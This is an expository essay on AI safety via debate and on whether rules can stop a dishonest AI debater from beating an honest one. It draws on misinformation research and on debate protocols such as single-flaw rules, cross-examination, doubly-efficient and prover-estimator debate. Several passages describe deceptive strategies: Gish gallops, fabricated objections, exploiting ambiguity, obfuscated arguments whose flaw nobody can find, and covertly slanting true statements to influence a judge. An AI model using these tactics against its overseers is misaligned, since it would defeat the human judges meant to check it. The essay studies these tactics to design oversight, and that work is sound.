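People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. According to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, repetition makes even false and implausible statements seem truer.

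A dishonest debater could exploit this by restating its claim in every turn. The honest debater also has to mention the claim to refute it, which could make it more familiar still. Researchers once worried that corrections might therefore strengthen belief in a myth, which they called the familiarity backfire effect. In an influential early experiment, a "myths vs. facts" message about vaccines seemed to worsen attitudes to vaccination after half an hour. The experiment was never published, and *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports that later studies have not consistently reproduced the effect. One of them followed people for three weeks and found no sign that correcting a myth raised belief above its starting point. The reminders that Wong and colleagues tested also repeated the false claim, yet they reduced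 its influence. An honest debater can therefore probably quote a false claim to refute it without strengthening belief in it.

In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported a different backfire effect, in which a correction could strengthen a false belief among people whose politics the belief suited. In their best-known example, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. This would be a serious problem for debate, because refuting a lie would then help the liar. But Wood and Porter later looked for the effect across dozens of political issues and mostly failed to find it. Van Huijstee and colleagues call this replication only partly successful. Corrections may occasionally backfire, but the effect is no longer a good reason to expect refutation to fail in general.

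The format of a correction matters less than whether it explains anything. Swire-Thompson and colleagues showed 588 Americans misinformation about climate change, followed by a correction that put the myth first, put the fact first, or gave only the facts. The groups' beliefs did not differ reliably in accuracy, averaging 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 on a five-point scale. The myth-first group gave a lower estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, at 77%, while the other groups estimated 88% or 89% (the correction had said 97%). Across four experiments on various topics, however, Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that format makes little difference as long as the correction includes the key ingredients.

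*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations work better than bare retractions, and that detailed refutations seem to work better than one-sentence ones. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also says that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong, but that it reduces false beliefs without eliminating them.

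In the 2017 meta-analysis, more detailed corrections changed more minds, but studies with more detailed corrections also found more lingering influence from the false claim. One possible reason is that researchers write longer corrections for claims they expect to be hard to correct. Another is that a long refutation keeps people thinking about the false claim. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right, but the finding is a reason to doubt that an honest debater could remove the remaining influence simply by explaining more.

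### What a refuted lie could do to a verdict

If a refuted lie keeps even a little of its influence, it could decide the verdict when the rest of the debate is close. Critics of debate can make this argument without assuming that judges ignore refutations.

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the effect matters. Suppose 70% of judges would choose the correct answer if a certain lie had never come up, and that how far they lean towards it follows a bell curve. Now let the refuted lie push every judge towards the wrong answer:

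- A push of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly Walter and Tukachinsky's average, lowers the share choosing correctly to 66%.
- A push of 0.39, Simmons's figure for misinformation about science, lowers it to 55%.
- A push of 0.75 to 1.06, the range from the 2017 meta-analysis, lowers it to between 41% and 30%.

Debate would still work nearly as well as before under the smallest estimate, but most judges would get the answer wrong under the largest. All three figures assume that any remaining belief in the lie carries over fully to the verdict. The damage should be smaller when the lie is one of many things the judge considers.

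The verdict could also suffer more than the judge's stated beliefs would suggest. *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026), Van Huijstee's doctoral dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, concludes that corrections can debunk a claim and still do little to change people's attitudes and intentions. A verdict on a whole answer is arguably closer to an attitude than to a belief about one statement. The 2017 meta-analysis also found that false claims persist more strongly when people have come up with reasons to support them, as a conscientious judge may do when thinking an argument through before the rebuttal arrives.

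Several refuted lies might together influence a judge more than one does, which would make the Gish gallop effective even against an opponent with time to answer everything. The experiments covered here don't test this. A judge who repeatedly sees a debater caught lying may instead stop trusting it. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, readers were less influenced by an accuser they already knew to be unreliable.

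Training would tend to favour lies that still help a debater after the opponent has refuted them, just as it would favour lies that take a lot of work to refute. The experiments suggest that these could include false accusations against the other answer and false explanations for something the judge wants explained. To beat a false explanation, the honest debater might need to find the true one as well as refute the false one.

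## The case that the rules of debate make refutation cheap

Defenders of debate can accept most of Brandolini's principle and still deny that it applies to their method. In their view, refuting nonsense takes so much effort because people usually do it in lecture halls, on social networks or through press regulators, where the speaker can ignore the critic and seldom loses anything for being wrong. In a debate between AI systems, by contrast, the designers choose the rules.

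### One refutation is enough

In competitive debate, judges penalise a team that leaves an opposing argument unanswered, which is why a Gish gallop works. Irving and colleagues wanted a game in which it would fail. Under their single-flaw rule, a debater loses if its opponent shows that one of its statements is false or misleading, however many arguments it made.

The rule reverses the result of the earlier 300-second example, in which the honest debater could refute only three of 30 false claims. It now picks one claim, refutes it in 100 seconds and wins with 200 seconds left. Instead of enough time to refute everything, it needs only

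*R* ≥ *r*<sub>min</sub>,

where *R* is its speaking time and *r*<sub>min</sub> is the time needed to refute the weakest of the opponent's false claims.

Extra claims now hurt the debater who makes them. If the 30 claims take between 20 and 180 seconds each to refute, the honest debater can choose the 20-second one. It can also try more than once. If the judge accepts a sound refutation only half the time, three separate attempts give a 7 in 8 chance that at least one succeeds, assuming that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The dishonest debater can still gain by making one claim that takes more than 300 seconds to refute, so its best response is to choose such a claim and say very little else.

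The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows through guesses and refutations, and some of his followers reject Brandolini's principle for similar reasons. Elliot Temple argues in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* that a single error is often enough to refute an idea, whatever its merits, just as one mistake in an engine can crash an otherwise excellent aeroplane. *Brandolini's Law*, a dictionary entry that summarises Temple's view, says the principle depends on scoring arguments by points, where each supporting statement earns a claim ten points and the critic has to win them all back. If an unsupported claim starts with no points, a critic can fully answer it by asking for a source, which takes fewer words than making the claim.

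This also deals with a cause of the asymmetry suggested in *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), which is that people can raise a possibility on thin evidence while their critics have to disprove it conclusively. A judge can hold both debaters to the same standard. But according to the dictionary entry, clear counterexamples aren't always available, and a liar who fabricates sources can force the critic to do real research. An AI debater can fabricate a source in a sentence, so the judge would need some way to look sources up.

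### The answer stays fixed

The rules also stop a debater from abandoning its answer when the debate goes badly. If Alice in the holiday example switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues think Bob should win, because his answer, Bali, was enough to beat Alaska. They admit this would be unnatural in a conversation between people, who are supposed to learn from each other, but they expect a fully trained debater to open with its best answer.

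"AI safety via debate" (2018) describes an experiment that tested how much it matters whether the liar must commit to an answer in advance. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few of its pixels. In one version, the liar named a wrong digit at the start and won only if the judge found it more likely than the true one. In the other, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge made any wrong guess. The table shows how often the judge identified the digit from random pixels, and how often the honest debater won each version.

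| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Liar can change its claim | Liar commits to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, debate without commitment added 11.5 percentage points, and commitment added another 25.5. Some of that second gain arises because a judge comparing two digits has fewer ways to go wrong than a judge choosing among ten. But the experimenters also favored the committed liar by playing out all nine possible lies for each image and counting a win for the liar if any of them worked.

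Commitment also made the order of play matter less. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7%.

The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to their rule that debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. This seemingly harmless rule made some lies hard to refute. For example, an honest debater couldn't show that a 5 is not an 8 by revealing an empty pixel where the 8 would have a stroke.

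Requiring a fixed answer would not have stopped the student debater in *The Dark Arts*, who defended loan forgiveness throughout the round and changed only the reason for it. The judge also has to hold debaters to their supporting statements. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey call such commitments critical to the success of debate. In their example, one debater says a brown patch in a hidden photograph is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each statement limits what its speaker can say next, until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge can check. The debater describing the real photograph stays consistent without trying, while the liar has to keep inventing details that fit everything it has already said.

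Experimenters still use the weaker form of the rule. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to argue for the assigned statement through all three rounds and never to concede, but the instruction did not cover the reasons debaters gave for the statement.

### Equal opponents and a judge who hears the reply

An AI debater can face a copy of itself, whereas Chambliss faced a far more practised opponent on questions outside his field. Irving and colleagues require evenly matched debaters because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

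Two identical debaters can still differ in who speaks last. The designers could have them speak simultaneously, or run every debate twice with the order swapped. Kovařík and Carey suggest using the swap as a test, since if it changes the outcome much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test is useful because nobody has to know the right answer to run it.

Equally capable debaters can also face tasks of unequal difficulty. Kovařík and Carey describe "unfair questions", such as whether 20 separate conditions all hold. If they do, the honest debater has to establish every one, while its opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. A judge can reduce this problem by treating silence as agreement, so that the honest debater needs to prove only what its opponent disputes. In the cat-or-dog game that Irving and colleagues played, each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice said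 a pixel was green and Bob didn't use his reveal to contradict her, the judge could assume it was green.

Speed and reach matter much less in a debate than online, because the judge reads both the claim and the reply. Online, many people who see a rumour presumably never see the fact-check. Irving and colleagues also want statements to be short, partly for safety. They think one short sentence is unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous, so an AI that tried would need several, and its opponent could point out the attempt between them.

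### How a dispute narrows to one number

These rules help partly because a refutation can be shorter than the argument it attacks. Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how two debaters can reduce a large disagreement to a question a judge can check in moments.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 180. The debate then goes as follows:

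1. Alice has to say how many of her primes are below 512 and how many are 512 or above. The judge checks that the two figures add up to 180.
2. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong. Say she claims 97 and 83. Bob picks the upper half.
3. Alice splits her 83 between the numbers from 512 to 767 and those from 768 to 1,023. The true figures are 38 and 37, so again at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks a false one.
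4. Each pick halves the range. After ten picks a single number is left, perhaps 1,023, which Alice has counted as prime.
5. The judge divides 1,023 by 3, gets 341, and Alice loses.

The judge has done ten additions and one check, instead of testing about a thousand numbers. Doubling the range adds only one pick, so a lie about the primes below a billion would take about 30 picks to expose. Bob never has to state the right total or explain how he knows it.

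An honest Alice is safe in this game. If she says 172 and splits correctly each time, her claims about every half Bob challenges and about the last number are right.

The flaw in the example is easy to show, but Bob still has to know which half is false, which more or less requires counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues assume debaters have unlimited computing power, but real debaters don't, and some arguments contain flaws that neither side can feasibly find.

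### When the objection is the lie

Calling a true claim false takes no more effort than telling any other lie, so the single-flaw rule could help the dishonest debater. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an experiment on training AI systems with feedback from other AI systems, includes a prompt that instructs a critic to convince the judge, with one argument, that a correct solution contains a fatal flaw. The critic is to do this by inventing a plausible error or misdescribing a valid step.

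In the 300-second example, suppose the honest debater spends 100 seconds making ten true claims, and the dishonest debater spends all 300 making 30 false objections, at 10 seconds each. If each objection takes 100 seconds to answer, the honest debater can answer only two in the remaining 200 seconds, which leaves 28 unanswered. If the judge counts even one unanswered objection as an exposed flaw, the honest debater loses. A carelessly worded single-flaw rule is therefore worse for the honest side than no rule.

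Defenders of debate answer that an objection is also a statement, so a debater should lose if its objection turns out to be false. Under that rule, an honest debater who faces 30 false objections needs to refute only one of them to win.

Some debate protocols are designed so that refuting a false claim takes little effort. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one such protocol, debate with cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced. One debater works through a computation step by step, and the other can accept each step or stop the debate by declaring that step inaccurate. The judge then checks only the disputed step, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate. Because an objection ends the debate, the objector can make only one, and loses if it is false.

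Irving and colleagues describe a similar effect in an imagined debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Bob replies that the lemma follows from earlier results, and the two narrow the dispute until the judge only has to decide whether one statement follows from three others that both debaters accept. If it does, Alice can't move on to a different lemma, because she said this was the *first* mistake.

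Li and colleagues restrict the objector further. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show by calculation that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts or choose one part for further examination. He cannot write an objection in his own words. Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, as long as she can find a correct breakdown that isn't too sensitive to such errors.

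Debates in ordinary language are harder to control. The alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses them in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, where he calls an argument that defeats a proposal a "defeater". An AI trained only to produce defeaters would learn to argue convincingly against almost anything, including good proposals. To avoid this, Demski assumes that "defeaters have defeaters", meaning that if an argument is bad, someone can explain why to the judge.

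He also proposes a way to score debates so that fake defeaters don't pay. After each turn, a debater gains one point if its reply seems to defeat the previous statement, and the debater it defeated loses two. Conceding costs nothing further. Suppose a fake objection convinces the judge at first, and let *q* be the probability that the opponent then defeats it. On average the objection earns

1 − 2*q*,

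which is negative if *q* is more than one half. If the penalty were one point instead of two, the average would be 1 − *q*, and a debater would gain from bluffing whenever there was any chance that the opponent would fail to reply.

The same formula applies to honest objections. A debater gains by pointing out a real flaw only if the opponent has less than a one-half chance of giving a convincing false reply. Demski calls this "a pretty high bar". The scoring favours honesty only if judges accept true refutations more than half the time and false ones less than half the time. That assumption is close to the central claim the scoring was meant to support.

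In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Demski about the worst case, in which every honest argument also has a dishonest counterargument that convinces the judge. Shah argued that the game then can't distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule could make honesty the only stable strategy, and the winner might simply be whoever speaks last. Demski agreed, and conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to a simple win or loss. He still suspects that every claim has some convincing counterargument, but thinks that false counterarguments may be much harder to find than true ones. If so, the rules favor honest debaters only as long as training fails to find the false counterarguments.

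Temple's view has the same problem. A reader of *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* replied that critics can be criticised too, and that a contradiction between a claim and a criticism doesn't show which is false. Observers once mistakenly reported canals on Mars, for example. Temple answered that a decisive criticism is one that cannot be true if the claim is true, and that anyone may later change their mind about either. This definition narrows the judge's task to a single dispute but doesn't help the judge decide which side is right.

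A losing debater could also avoid engaging with the opponent's argument. Demski imagines someone arguing that 2 + 2 = 5 who refuses to say which step of the opponent's proof is wrong and instead offers a long argument of their own. To address this, Shah proposes making the debaters examine both arguments in parallel, which doubles the work.

### Arguments with no single flaw to find

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the single-flaw rule becomes "subtle" for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. A person who needs four bedrooms can reject a three-bedroom house on that fact alone, but no single point decides the choice if it depends on the garden, the price, the neighbours and the kitchen.

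Kovařík and Carey model debates of this kind with independent pieces of evidence. They measure each piece in log-odds, a scale on which independent evidence adds up, and assume that both debaters make only true statements, starting with their strongest. The judge's error then depends on how much evidence each side has left to present when time runs out.

Suppose the judge starts undecided. The honest debater has 40 small facts worth 0.1 each in log-odds, and the dishonest debater has three striking facts worth 0.8 each. All the evidence together favours the honest side by 4.0 to 2.4, which would make its answer about 83% likely. But after three turns each, the judge has heard evidence worth 0.3 for the honest answer and 2.4 against it, and gives that answer a probability of about 11%. The honest debater would need 25 turns to pull ahead. The single-flaw rule doesn't help the honest debater,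 because every statement was true.

The honest debater could instead summarise all 40 facts in one statement and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when the considerations can simply be added together, as they can here, but aren't sure it works in general. They also suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the debater has overstated it.

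Li and colleagues work through a case where summarising succeeds. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the judge will agree if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 qualify. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without knowing in advance which papers are bad, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. Ten independent tries would catch her about 94% of the time.

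But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol avoids this by making Alice lose for relying on such a sensitive argument, even if the count really is 50 to 49. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a conclusion that one fuzzy human judgement could reverse deserves little trust. The honest side can therefore lose some close questions. Even if Alice is right about the majority, an opponent who notices that she has honestly misjudged one paper can win by pointing to it.

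True statements can also use up an honest debater's time. Kovařík and Carey describe "distracting evidence", a fact that looks like a fatal problem until the other side explains it away. In the holiday debate, Bob answered Alice's point about the passport in one sentence. He would have needed four if he had to show that expedited service exists, that the traveller qualifies for it, that an appointment is free and that the post is running normally. In the model, a single distraction can waste any number of turns, so Brandolini's ratio can return even when nobody says anything false. In principle the single-flaw rule also covers misleading statements, but Bob would still need those four sentences to show that this one was misleading.

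Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can win with the right answer while choosing which true statements to make in order to influence the judge on some other matter. In their model of cross-examination, the debater can slant each report too slightly for a challenge to succeed, yet the total information it covertly passes to the judge grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Whether judges can follow the rules

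Judges may find the single-flaw rule unnatural to apply. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, and the judge is tempted to go on believing the convincing one. They suggest giving judges explicit instructions, but a judge may understand an instruction and still be swayed.

In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments on this question in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and judges, because AI systems could not yet debate in natural language. They guessed that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but would reinforce the biases of judges below it. They stressed that this was only an intuition, and that the threshold might vary from question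 to question.

If ordinary people fall below the threshold, researchers might be able to find or train better judges. Irving and Askell hoped for "superjudges", an idea they took from research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. In the same research, brief training improved people's forecasts for a year or more.

Irving and Askell also warned that an honest debater could win such an experiment for reasons that wouldn't carry over to AI. In the cat-or-dog game, a judge could ask both debaters to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI might not. They also wanted debaters to practise, because a test with unpractised liars could miss a winning dishonest strategy.

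An honest expert lost one of Irving and Askell's informal trials. Two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question about complexity classes, which group problems by how hard they are to compute. The layperson judging the debate misunderstood the question at the outset and so decided that the liar was the honest one. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding and never corrected it. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

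## The case that it depends on whether the flaw can be found

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Irving, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people to find rules under which an honest expert would reliably beat a dishonest one. Their results are the main basis for a third position, common among researchers who work on debate. These researchers accept that good rules can keep refutations short and let a debater win with just one. But the honest debater still has to find a flaw in the argument, and for some arguments that may take far more work than making the argument did.

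### Physics debates between people

The team used people as stand-ins for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, and the team expected the same of a very capable AI.

The questions in *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the problem debated it in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

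At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, but this format didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then added a new question to regain control of the conversation.

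The team then had each debater make a few short claims and object to the other's. The next round dealt with only one disputed claim, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water, or the ice and the air together, which don't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the disputed step. With 250 characters per argument, the honest debater couldn't reliably explain the trick.

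Cross-examination was the team's answer to this. A debater may question a copy of its opponent that was saved when the opponent made a statement, so the copy doesn't know where the debate went next. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the spill no longer follows. If it says that the air is included, the claim about sinking lower is false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back and replayed a debate when an answer came as a surprise. The team also designed, but had not tested, a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer.

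Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list further tricks and the rules that the team added against them:

- Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that were misleading together. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether a set of claims really supported the answer.
- A dishonest debater could return to the same question forever. Choosing what to discuss next now cost a small part of the debater's score.
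- A dishonest debater could exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever came closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. The team switched to scoring debaters by how much probability they gave to what turned out to be true. In the other 2% of cases, the honest debater had given the truth 200 times as much probability as the liar, which more than makes up for its small losses.

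This is fairly good evidence that people can exploit loosely structured debates, because the team saw it happen repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that the new rules work, since the team improved them through trial debates among its own members and contractors and didn't run a controlled comparison.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

None of these rules stopped one kind of dishonest argument. Barnes ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they do if no energy is lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could appeal to the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong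 but couldn't say where.

In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is too large for either to find its few faulty steps by checking at random.

A debater can make an argument with a hidden flaw without knowing where the flaw is. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a related statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true. It then claims that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. Because *F* is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. The first is false if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, so a debater who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which. Defending both claims in the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

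Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not where the mistake is. If the debater challenges a step at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge finds that the step is true and the honest debater loses. In the prime-counting game, Bob could narrow the dispute by halves because he knew which half Alice had miscounted. Here he would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is also about one in 1,000. The honest debater would need about 700 random challenges for an even chance of finding the false step, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A system trained by debate would win 99.9% of the time with arguments like this, so training would encourage them.

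The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can also depend on many steps all being true. Suppose an honest debater gives 1,000 true steps, and its opponent says there must be a mistake but admits it can't find it. The judge sees almost the same thing as with an obfuscated argument: a long argument, a step that turns out to be true when checked, and a vague complaint. The judge therefore has to either let obfuscated arguments win or make long honest ones lose.

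Sometimes the honest debater can explain why one argument deserves more suspicion than another. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. To know which claim is false, the honest debater would more or less have to factor the number. But Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to be a problem in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than following a proof that the test works. Failing to find a mistake in the dishonest debater's argument would then be much weaker evidence that the argument is right than failing to find one in the proof.

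Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. An expert might feel that an argument approaches a problem in a messy way, but that feeling comes from solving many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It is therefore unclear how often an opponent new to the argument would fail to find them.

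### How this differs from Brandolini's principle

In many classic examples of Brandolini's principle, the critic already knows what is wrong but needs a long time to explain it. Eugenie Scott knew why the creationists' use of Stephen Jay Gould was misleading, but her listeners needed a biology lesson to understand the problem. With an obfuscated argument, by contrast, finding the false step may be infeasible, even though the judge could check it in moments once someone found it.

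The imbalance can also be much larger than tenfold. Suppose the dishonest debater splits a claim in two each round and has to defend only the half under challenge. In ten rounds it states 20 claims, but the full argument has about 1,000 steps the honest debater might need to check, or 50 per claim stated. In 20 rounds it states 40 claims, and the full argument has about a million steps, or 26,000 per claim. More speaking time wouldn't help the honest debater, because it has to find the flaw before it can point it out.

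Most ordinary misinformation isn't obfuscated in this sense. The claim that vaccines cause autism rested largely on one fraudulent paper and on stories about children who fell ill after vaccination, and critics could point to the problem with each. So the difficulties fact-checkers face are weak evidence of how common obfuscated arguments would be in AI debates. An AI trained to win might produce them far more often than people who spread rumours.

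### How little the judge has to read

Recent mathematics supports the idea that showing a flaw can take little work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the "debate query complexity" of a question as the minimum number of bits (ones and zeros) a judge has to read to decide a debate about it correctly.

Suppose the answer comes from a calculation with about 1,000 steps, each a simple logical operation on two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the calculation or gives the number of a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads this number, which takes ten bits, and Alice's results for that step and its two inputs, which take three more. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits instead of 13, because each doubling of the number of steps adds one bit.

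Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every question a debate of manageable length can settle, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, no debate can let the judge read much less.

However, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find the faulty step however much computation that takes. The proof therefore answers the worry about long refutations but not the one about obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

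Little ordinary misinformation would meet the assumptions. A false statistic calculated from a public dataset comes close, since everyone can agree on the calculation and the judge can check one line of it. But a rumour that a politician took a bribe has no agreed list of steps to check, and the dispute may come down to whether a witness is lying, which the judge can't determine by reading a few bits.

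### Making the liar write everything out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take, and it wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

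The protocol achieves this by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. In the example with 1,000 steps, the honest debater still checks all of them, but the liar now has to write them all, so the two do roughly equal work. The honest debater predicts what a person would say about each step, finds the false one and asks the judge to rule on it. Extra computing power doesn't help the liar, because it can't make a false step true.

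Human judgements are often uncertain, so a second version of the protocol allows people to disagree as long as Alice can predict how much. Suppose she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one because its method is flawed, and predicts that three in four people would agree with her. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

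This version also requires that if the probability of each of these judgements changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². If *K* is 1,000, as it could be when 1,000 uncertain steps all matter, *K*² is a million, and it would be easier to ask people about every step. Ignoring constant factors, the protocol saves human effort on an argument with 1,000 steps only if *K* is well below 32, which is about the square root of 1,000. The constant factors are so large that even if *K* is 2, the protocol as written requires tens of millions of judgements on the disputed step. The result therefore shows how the number of judgements grows, but it isn't a practical procedure.

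The main limitation is that someone must be able to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own version is short. A programmer under the same requirement would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone reviewed it.

Ordinary misinformation often meets this requirement, since many false claims rest on short arguments. Donald Trump's story about a child who became autistic after a vaccination depends on the unstated step that whatever follows a vaccination was caused by it. Nobody could make him state that step on television, but a debate protocol could require him to, and the opponent would then challenge it.

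It is much less clear that ordinary misinformation meets the assumption about judges. The protocol treats human judgement as the standard of truth for each step, but some false claims last because many people get one step wrong. If most raters think the timing proves the vaccine was to blame, the liar will win. Fabricated evidence is another problem, because the false step in a fraudulent paper may be a line of data that looks reasonable, and neither the opponent nor the judge can tell from the text that someone made it up.

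### Making the arguer find the error

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to explore only part of it, and obfuscated arguments become a problem again. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this by changing who has to locate the error:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
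2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true. He doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.
5. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong. The amount depends on the size of the error.

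To see how this defeats an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice splits her claim into ten subclaims, splits one of those into ten, and splits one of those into ten again. Fully expanded, the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false in the first round, 1% in the second and 0.1% in the third. If Alice claims that 0.1% is too high, she gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the one where it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Under the earlier rules Bob had to find the false step to win, but now Alice gains on average only if she knows more than Bob about where it is.

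But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all 1,000 steps are true and all of them matter, he can still claim that one is false and give each step a 0.1% chance of being false. Alice knows he is wrong, but his error on any single step is tiny and earns her almost nothing.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require true arguments to be "stable". If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, for a fixed number *ρ*. In the earlier example where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, *ρ* is about 4. To overturn the claim, Bob would have to be off by about 25 percentage points on the supporting papers, an error that an honest Alice can exploit. When the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps to be true, *ρ* is 1,000. The rewards also grow each round, so catching Bob late makes up for what Alice lost earlier.

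Only true arguments need to be stable. A dishonest Alice still loses on average if her argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' pull request example, an AI submits a large change to a piece of software, and a reviewer who can't find a bug can still ask for more tests until the evidence is convincing.

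The guarantee has important limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get particular ones wrong. The bound on Bob's computing power grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, and going from two to ten raises it at least 16-million-fold. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing that strategy needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem also contained an error, which a new definition of stability fixed.

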